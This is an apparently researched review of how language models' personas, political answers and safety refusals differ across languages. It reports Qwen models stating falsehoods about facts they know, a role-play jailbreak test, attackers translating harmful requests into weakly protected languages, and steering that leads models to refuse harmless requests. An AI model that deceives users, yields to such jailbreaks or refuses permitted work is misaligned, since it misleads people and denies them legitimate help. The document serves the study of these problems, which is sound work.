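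This comparison covers only eight languages, and it measures movement along the English axis. When two directions have a similarity of 0.378, only 38% of a movement along one shows up along the other, so a large movement along the Swahili axis could look small when measured along the English one. The suggestion also fits poorly with the role-playing results. If the model were closer to leaving its assistant persona in low-resource languages, we might expect it to take on other roles more readily in them, but it did so less than half as often as in high-resource languages.

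Finally, language models produced the unchecked translations and did all the judging. Translation and judging errors would probably be most common in the languages where the axes differed most from English.

### Why does Chinese stand apart?

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text among the 30 languages, but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average similarity with the other 29 axes was lower still, at 0.509. The Chinese axis was also the longest, at 28.25 units compared with 23.17 for English, so the model's assistant persona doesn't seem faint or poorly formed in Chinese.

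The Chinese axis is 28.25 units long and has a similarity of 0.621 to the English axis, so about 17.5 units of it lie along the English direction. That is three-quarters of the length of the English axis. The remaining component, at right angles to the English direction, is about 22 units long. The Chinese axis therefore includes much of the distinction that the model makes in English, plus a larger one that the English axis lacks.

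Yoo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the addition is a habit of following rules. Qwen comes from a Chinese laboratory, and Qwen3 models decline to answer some politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answer them falsely. Training on such a narrow behaviour could have changed the broader persona. The researchers cite as support that "adherence" is among the words the Jacobian lens associates with the assistant's end of the Chinese axis. This evidence is weak, because the same short list includes two sexual terms.

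The model's behaviour gives more reason to suspect that the persona differs by language. In a test of a role-play jailbreak, before any steering, the model gave clear and useful help in 51% of replies across nine languages, but never in Chinese. An assistant persona that is stricter in Chinese could explain this, but so could more safety training in Chinese that left the rest of the assistant's character unchanged.

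Some of the difference between the Chinese and English Assistant Axes could be common to Chinese in any model. Scherbakov and colleagues found that Mandarin stories gave slightly different concept directions from stories in the other four languages, not only in Qwen but also in Llama and Gemma, which both come from American companies. This Mandarin difference was already present at the embedding layer, so it may partly reflect vocabulary or script. But it was only about a tenth as long as the concept directions, enough to turn one by about 7 degrees at most, while the Chinese and English Assistant Axes are about 52 degrees apart.

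The Chinese exception is the study's best evidence for a distinct assistant in one language. A shortage of text can't explain it, and Qwen's developer had more reason to shape the assistant separately in Chinese than in any other language. But if the Chinese axis were equally distinct in models from American companies, Qwen's training would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Directions for single traits

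Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a method that uses the name and description of a trait, such as "evil", to find a direction, which is a pattern of activity in the model that controls the trait. Kim and Kang (2026) tested whether such directions transfer between languages. Yoo and colleagues report that Kim and Kang's "evil" directions transferred better from a high-resource language to a low-resource one than the other way round.

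An earlier study, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar asymmetry for values. It tested how accurately a direction from one language could detect a value concept in another, compared with the second language's own direction. In chat versions of LLaMA and Qwen, directions transferred mainly from high-resource to low-resource languages. In BLOOMZ, another multilingual model, transfer was more balanced, except in languages with extremely little text.

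This asymmetry fits one trait shared across languages better than a separate trait in each. If the model represented "evil" differently in English and Swahili, directions should transfer poorly both ways. If the representation is shared but harder to measure in Swahili, an accurate English direction will work in Swahili, while an inaccurate Swahili direction will work poorly in English. Poor measurement can have a large effect. When Scherbakov and colleagues used eight stories for each side of a concept, two directions for the same concept had a similarity of 0.39 to 0.47, compared with more than 0.9 with 128 per side.

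Whole personalities can also carry over between languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) isolated the weight changes produced by training a model on English dialogue with a given personality, then merged them into a Korean and a Chinese model. Both models' personalities changed in the intended direction. The Chinese model was adapted from Llama 3.1, so its internal structure may have been close to that of the English original.

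The Assistant Axis fits this account less well. Two Swahili runs agreed closely with each other, so noise alone doesn't explain why the Swahili axis differs from the English one. In the steering test, each language's own axis also worked slightly better on average than the English one, which we would not expect if the English axis were just a better measurement of the same direction.

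## Why do some models answer political questions differently in Chinese and English?

Models answer some political questions differently in Chinese and English because they were trained on different texts in the two languages, and because Chinese developers also train their models to avoid certain topics or change what they say about them. Both languages have plenty of text, so a shortage can't be the main reason. The difference in texts affects American models too, and mainly changes how favourably they write about China. The extra training makes some Chinese models refuse to answer, change the subject or give false answers about facts they have learned. The developer's country matters because it determines which rules the company must follow, but models from the same country can still differ widely.

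### Language or developer?

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the two influences directly. They took 30 China-related issues from American news, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and 30 U.S.-related issues from Chinese news, such as U.S. policy on Taiwan. They asked four models to write letters, reports, novel plots and other texts about each issue in English and Chinese, using 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text as for the issue, against it or neutral.

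The table shows the percentage of texts in favour minus the percentage against, calculated from their results.

| Model | Developer's country | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | U.S. issues, in English | U.S. issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
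| Qwen3 | China | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On the China issues, every model wrote more favourably in Chinese than in English, by 17 to 43 percentage points. The Chinese models were also more favourable than the American ones, and the average gap was wider in Chinese (about 24 points) than in English (about 9 points).

On the U.S. issues, language had a smaller effect. In Chinese, the American models became slightly more favourable and the Chinese models became less favourable. If all four had simply learned the same attitudes from Chinese text, they should have moved in the same direction. These scores are hard to interpret because favouring a U.S.-related issue doesn't always mean favouring the United States. For example, one of the issues is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the U.S.

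Lim and Röttger measure both effects with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and rises as the distributions differ more. Averaged over all the issues, it was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between developers' countries. The effect of language was therefore almost a fifth larger, although the developer's country mattered more on many U.S. issues. These numbers don't show what percentage of the bias comes from each source, because they aren't shares of a total. The estimate for country is uncertain because it rests on only two models from each country. On China issues in Chinese, the two American models were 24 points apart, which is as large as the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

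Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger group of models (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages, then had each model rate how positive its own description was. Ratings in Chinese were relatively favourable to figures with pro-China positions. Ratings in Russian favoured Russia and were more critical of the West, while those in English, French and Spanish closely resembled one another. The researchers subtracted each language's average rating, so a habit of describing everyone more warmly in Chinese can't explain the result.

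They also found that models from different regions differed in much the same way as answers in those regions' main languages, and that region and language together had a larger effect. This doesn't show that developers chose these positions, despite the study's title. A Chinese company's model may also have learned from more Chinese text, and the study can't separate that effect from deliberate training.

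Language can matter much less when a question doesn't concern a particular government. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each voted almost identically across languages on Swiss referendums, and language usually shifted models' positions on the Political Compass Test only slightly.

### State media in the training text

The Chinese government influences much of the Chinese-language text about politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for that influence in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They searched its Chinese part for documents that shared long passages with newspaper articles the government had scripted or with articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents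 that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They identified pages by web address and found that state outlets' own sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another open collection. The two results are compatible because other sites copy official text. Only 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches came from a known government or news site, and those matches also made up about 0.2% of all their Chinese documents.

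State media's share can be much higher in languages with less text, reaching 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. But Li and colleagues count the outlets of every government, including independent public broadcasters and the U.S.-funded Radio Free Asia, so the Uyghur figure doesn't measure the Chinese government's share.

To test whether state-controlled news in the training data can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B on different sets of Chinese documents, then gave each copy ordinary post-training in English. When asked questions in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles gave answers more favourable to China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web text had weaker effects. The change was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in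 Japanese, which shares some characters with Chinese, and to a lesser extent in other languages.

Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 is the best evidence that source texts alone can make a model's political answers depend on language, since the researchers did not train the model to avoid any topic. The effect may not be as large in commercial models, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese, and a few thousand articles could influence it more than they would a model already trained on a great deal of Chinese. However, the researchers also repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

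They also found the expected pattern in commercial American models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about Chinese politics, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. An automated judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. The researchers report that the results held for the models that were newest when the study was published.

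State media may not be the only cause. People writing in Chinese may view China more favourably for other reasons, and censorship both removes criticism and promotes official views. Waight and colleagues therefore compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the media were less free, models wrote more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. This correlation supports their explanation, but countries with less press freedom differ in many other ways.

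### Training on sensitive topics

Chinese developers also have a legal reason to control what their models say. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could undermine national unity or state power. Companies must pass a security assessment before release. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (CEIAS, 2026) describes a required test of 2,000 questions. A model must either refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions.

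Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country made a much larger difference than the language. By contrast, Lim and Röttger found that language usually mattered more than the developer's country for how favourably models wrote about China.

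The difference between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that the refusals depend on the topic. They kept a political request the same and changed only the country it concerned. Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. The models were also more likely to refuse requests to help organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. Language affected the form of the response, with more deflections in Chinese.

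CEIAS, an institute in Bratislava, tested whether the same habits affect answers about other countries. It asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, with Taiwan analysed separately. Claude scored how much each answer discussed China instead of the country in question. The table shows how often answers did this to a significant degree on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
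|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM-5 mostly answered the question in English but often switched to official Chinese positions in Mandarin. Qwen 3.5 shows that a Chinese model doesn't have to do this, although it also did badly on questions about other countries' Taiwan policy, failing 86% of them in English. All four developers face the same national rules, so the differences between their models probably come from how each company trains them or from the services that run them. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to providers that may add their own instructions. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language and used automatic translation.

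Some censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's programming interface sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Errors from a filter like this are not evidence about the model's character.

Refusal counts can also overstate or understate censorship. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. But the count included some replies in which a model said it didn't know the person, which isn't censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) found only 13 clear refusals across 10,030 sensitive prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's developer. But a model that rarely refuses can still give false or evasive answers.

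### Knowing a fact but not stating it

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused or made false claims, but occasionally answered correctly. The researchers chose questions that produced many false answers, so the results don't show how common false answers are overall.

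The correct answers suggest that the models have learned more facts than their answers usually include. To test this, Casademunt and colleagues trained the smaller model to answer honestly on unrelated subjects. Across ten replies to each question, the share of known facts included in its answers rose from 26% to 73%. The training contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the model must already have learned those facts. Both models could also often identify their own false answers as false when the researchers presented them as another model's work.

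If a model states a fact about an event in English and denies it in Chinese, it may lack that knowledge in Chinese, or it may have it in both languages but tend to state it only in English. Training on more Chinese text about the event might help in the first case but not in the second. Casademunt and colleagues studied topics rather than prompt languages, so they did not test how often each case occurs. A researcher could check by asking the model, in Chinese, whether its denial is true. If it reliably labels the denial as false, missing knowledge isn't the problem.

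### A different character or one with extra rules?

A single assistant with rules for certain topics explains refusals and inserted official positions better than a separate Chinese character does. The behaviour depends heavily on the subject and on whether the request concerns China. It also weakens after training unrelated to Chinese politics. In some models, the rules apply more strongly in Chinese, but GLM-5's answers can be explained without a separate Chinese character, just as a company spokesperson can follow different instructions in different countries without having a second personality.

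The favourable tone of American models in Chinese needs another explanation, because their developers have no comparable duty to protect the Chinese government's image. Differences between the Chinese and English training texts can explain it, even if the model's character is the same in both languages. The same assistant could summarise its training texts about Xi Jinping in each language and produce a more favourable account in Chinese.

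Still, these explanations may be incomplete. Buyl and colleagues found shifts on many political themes at once, which could reflect a broader outlook. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Casademunt and colleagues tested, also has an unusually distinct Assistant Axis in Chinese, possibly because of its political training.

The most informative experiment would remove the political training in Chinese and then test the model's Chinese answers on non-political subjects, such as how it advises on family conflicts or how candidly it assesses a business plan. If only the political answers changed, the training had added a rule. If the other answers also became more like the English ones, the rule was part of a broader character.

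Researchers could test American models by asking the same question about a political figure in Chinese and English, supplying the same documents each time. If the answers then matched, the original difference probably came from the models' training data. If the models still selected and judged the evidence differently in Chinese, and also did so on subjects far from Chinese politics, a separate character in Chinese would be a more plausible explanation.

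## Can training make a model behave alike in every language, and should it?

Training can make a model's refusals much more consistent across languages, but it works less well in languages the model handles poorly. Refusal training in English carries over to many other languages, though not completely. Training can also make a model's cultural assumptions more uniform, but this sometimes reduces its local knowledge. The case for uniformity is strong for safety limits and much weaker for tone and contested values.

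Attempts to close the gaps also test the explanations for them. If a model refuses less often in Latvian because its training was uneven, suitable training should fix the problem.

### Safety training in ten languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, ran an early test with discouraging results. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, on an English safety dataset and its machine translations into nine other languages. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian.

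Shen and colleagues tried two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The researchers also tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2, whose safety training data Meta has not described in detail.

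In the table, the relevant rate is the share of all replies that addressed the request, either by helping or by refusing. The harmful rate is the share of those relevant replies that gave harmful help.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful: high-resource | Harmful: low-resource | Relevant: high-resource | Relevant: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
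| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, and a gap appeared only with safety training. Fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 11 points in high-resource languages and by 2 in low-resource ones.

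The reward model helps explain why reinforcement learning worked poorly. It picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. If a reward model can't distinguish a refusal in Igbo from harmful advice, its scores give the language model no useful training signal.

Shen and colleagues argue that the gap arises because the model saw too little Hausa or Kamba in pretraining to learn from safety examples in those languages. The safety data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of examples could not have caused the gap, and training on a low-resource language alone didn't help.

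Their most direct test of this idea supports it only weakly. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. Poor translation is another possible cause, since a small translation model produced all the training examples in Hausa and Kamba.

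The harmful rate also excludes irrelevant replies, which were very common. Multiplying the two rates for Meta's chat version suggests that the model gave harmful help with roughly 32% of all requests in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. In Hausa, the model was less likely to refuse requests it understood, but it understood far fewer requests.

### How far does English training carry over?

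Krasnodębska and colleagues had better results with newer models and European languages. They started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing the refusal direction. They used direct preference optimisation, with 2,889 examples per language, to teach the models to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to new requests. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

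| Languages in the training data | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The researchers conclude that training only in English is not enough. This is true of the larger model, which still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training. But that training had removed about 87% of its harmful replies in the low-resource group. In the smaller model, English-only training worked better in that group than training in all 12 languages did.

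The 12-language set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of languages from the effect of more data. The single-language runs avoid this problem. After training on English, the smaller model gave harmful replies to 6.2% of requests in Latvian. After training on Latvian, it gave harmful replies to 8.1% of requests in Latvian and 35% in English. Safety training therefore carried over much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English, and English examples worked slightly better in Latvian than Latvian examples did. This fits a shared refusal mechanism that English examples can train more effectively, and would be surprising if the model had a separate character in each language.

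However, Meta had already post-trained these models before their refusals were disabled. The new training may have repaired a mechanism that already worked across languages, whereas Shen and colleagues had to build one from scratch. The European languages are also all better covered than Kamba.

English-only training also reduced the share of replies that the smaller model wrote in the user's language, by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The model might therefore refuse to give a Slovak user harmful advice, but do so in a language the user can't read.

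Other studies disagree about how far safety training in English is enough. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that high-resource data contains useful safety knowledge, but that models can't reliably apply it in other languages without some training in them. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) infers that safety training in English inherently generalises to other languages, because a model steered from Spanish into English in the middle of a refusal continued to refuse. But the experiment shows only that a refusal already under way survives a change of language. In low-resource languages, the usual problem is that the model doesn't refuse in the first place.

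In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make safety training transfer more reliably between languages. They add a term to ordinary single-language safety training that pushes the model to represent the same meaning along parallel directions in different languages. What the model learns in one language should then apply in the others without a full set of safety examples in each.

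### Steering and its cost to harmless requests

Developers can also strengthen refusals by steering, which adds a "refusal direction" to the model's activations. This needs no retraining but can make the model refuse harmless requests too. To limit this, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* adds the direction only when a classifier applied to the model's activations flags a request as harmful.

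With a classifier calibrated only on high-resource languages, the models refused 54.5% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and 10.1% of harmless ones. Two existing steering methods made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also about 30% of harmless ones. Adding 32 low-resource examples to the classifier's calibration raised refusals to 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones. The classifier often worked without those examples for Qwen and Gemma, but it needed them for Llama.

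Even in the best of these results, the model fails to refuse a third of harmful requests. It also refuses about one in eight harmless requests from speakers of low-resource languages. Developers also have to take the direction from a language in which the model already refuses reliably, since Ivanova concluded that the directions from Bashkir and Tajik were too weak or noisy to use.

General tests of ability can fail to show that a model refuses harmless prompts. Faruna's steering made Llama 3 8B refuse every harmless prompt, yet Faruna reports that accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell by less than 0.35 percentage points in all the models. Krasnodębska and colleagues could have missed the same problem, because their training examples taught only refusals and they checked for side effects mainly with MMLU and ratings of fluency and correctness.

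### Training a model to agree with itself

Opinions and cultural assumptions pose a different problem, because there is often no correct answer to train towards. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, used a model's own most common answer as the target. They studied questions about everyday life in eight languages, including Greek, Indonesian and Persian. In their main example, a model is told that the user is British, but it names Shakespeare when asked about literature in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish.

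Their measure of consistency treats the eight languages as eight judges answering the same question. Suppose that six languages give answer A and two give answer B. Of the 28 possible pairs of languages, 15 agree on A and one agrees on B, so the observed agreement is 16/28, or 0.57. The measure then subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

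If chance agreement is 0.25, κ is 0.43. The researchers calculate both figures over the whole test. If a model always picked the same option, its answers would always match, but it would score 0. Each unusable reply counts as a unique answer, so it matches no other and lowers the score.

They built the training data in three steps.

1. The model answered each question in all eight languages, with no country named in the question.
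2. The answer that most languages gave became the preferred one, provided that at least two languages chose it and no other answer tied with it.
3. In languages where the model had answered differently, its own answer became the rejected one. In the others, the rejected answer was a random alternative.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, showing it the same question in all eight languages at once. They left out some questions so that the languages that disagreed most often wouldn't dominate the training.

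The table shows κ before and after this training, with and without a persona prompt such as "You are a person from Mexico". The last two columns show how often the answer matched the country in that prompt. All persona figures are averages over eight nationalities.

| Model | κ without persona: before | κ without persona: after | κ with persona: before | κ with persona: after | Matches country: before | Matches country: after |
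|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.409 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.473 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.658 | 0.618 | 0.664 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

The persona prompt alone raised κ by only 0.015 in two models and 0.037 in the third. If the answers varied only because the model was guessing where the user lived, specifying a nationality should have removed most of the variation. The model's guesses about the user therefore can't explain most of the inconsistency.

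Resck and colleagues describe the persona as the user's identity, but the prompt assigned it to the model. The models were also fairly small and often did not follow the prompt, which may explain some of the remaining variation. Some of it may also be ordinary instability of the kind Labat and colleagues found when they reordered the options within a single language.

Training helped more than the persona prompt did. The gains the researchers emphasise, 0.07 to 0.10, come from prompts with no persona. With the persona held fixed, which is the case the study is about, the average gains were 0.085, 0.049 and 0.046. Training also improved consistency in nearly every comparison when the models answered freely instead of choosing an option.

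After the training, Llama followed the persona's stated nationality less often, and its accuracy on questions about everyday life in the eight training countries fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A gentler version of the training recovered most of both losses. Consistency and following the persona are separate goals, since a model would be perfectly consistent if it gave a Mexican persona the typical American answer in every language.

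Consistency also rose among the languages with less text, but the training did not reliably narrow the gap between them and the others. In Qwen, consistency without a persona rose from 0.461 to 0.580 among the three languages with the most text and from 0.271 to 0.364 among the other five, so the gap grew slightly. In Gemma, the gap almost disappeared, but the initial gap was small and could have been due to chance.

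Resck and colleagues also looked at how Llama's answers form from layer to layer. In the later layers, the model increasingly favoured the answer typical of a country where people speak the prompt's language. For seven of the eight countries, this trend was steepest when the prompt was in that country's language. At least some of the inconsistency is therefore a pull towards a particular culture rather than noise.

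Steering is a less precise remedy for inconsistent answers across languages than prompting or preference training. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that, on questions that needed no correction, steering disturbed the answers about five times as much as prompting did and roughly ten times as much as preference training did.

### Safety limits

The case for uniformity is strongest for safety limits. A Yoruba speaker who asks about suicide methods should get the same protection as an English speaker. Attackers can also translate their requests into a language where a limit is weak, which undermines that limit for everyone. Uniform behaviour would also make models more predictable. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English, so developers often know little about how their models behave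 in other languages.

A model can refuse the same requests in every language without giving the same reply each time. Of the off-the-shelf models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest, with harmful replies to no more than 2% of requests. But it almost always refused with the same short English sentence, whatever language the user wrote in. If a suicidal user wrote in Latvian, a refusal in Latvian that pointed them to a local helpline would be just as strict and far more useful.

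Deciding what belongs inside the limit is harder. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same 14 categories of harm, taken from Meta's Llama Guard, in all 12 languages. Hardly anyone would object to including chemical weapons, but the list also covers defamation, hate and sexual content, where laws and customs differ even within Europe. If developers write the rules in English and then train a model to apply them everywhere, they may export American judgements along with the protection.

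### Contested values and tone

Developers could decide where a model's answers should be uniform across languages by using a scheme from *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for judging whether a text's values are appropriate. The scheme classifies issues by whether broad legal, scientific or ethical agreement exists. On consensus issues, an answer should follow the shared standard and not excuse misconduct. On pluralist issues, it should include the main viewpoints without promoting one, and respect local laws and sensitivities. The scheme also separates global issues from regional ones, so a consensus may hold only within one region.

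To show that such judgements vary, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge 500 question-and-answer pairs while posing as people from ten countries. No two personas agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, and the Arabic and German personas agreed on less than 70%. The personas reflect the model's impressions of national opinion, which can be inaccurate, so their disagreement is poor evidence of how much real people disagree.

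The scheme also leaves the hardest cases open. Chen and colleagues note that people often treat LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights in the United States and as a violation of traditional morality in many Arab countries. A model that respects local sensitivities might then give a gay teenager worse support in Arabic than in English. Respect for local law can also justify censorship, as the Chinese models' answers about Tiananmen Square show. Someone has to decide which issues have a consensus, and a government and its critics will often disagree about which ones do.

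Training a model to give the same answer to a contested question in every language could spread the values of a few rich countries, which models already lean towards. With the consensus method, the share of answers associated with the United States was up to 4.1 percentage points higher in the training targets than in the models' original answers. The trained models did not become noticeably more American, but Resck and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same method to impose one culture's answers in every language. They recommend consistency training only where a stated persona defines the expected culture, because adapting to the prompt's language is often appropriate otherwise. However, their method also made answers more uniform when the prompt stated no persona.

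Language is a poor guide to what a user wants, since people who share a language often disagree. If a user asks whether adult children must care for ailing parents, a model could set out the main views in every language and ask about the user's situation before giving advice. The advice would then depend much more on what users say about themselves than on the language they write in.

The case for uniformity is weakest for tone, because people expect different degrees of formality and directness in different languages, and a literal copy of English manners can sound rude. But tone can affect substance. In Anthropic's example, a model responds to the same business plan more warmly in Hindi and more critically in Russian. The Hindi speaker may invest money because of the encouragement. Anthropic says it is unsure how much of this variation is desirable. A reasonable minimum is that the model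 tells both users about the same flaws in the plan, however politely it describes them.
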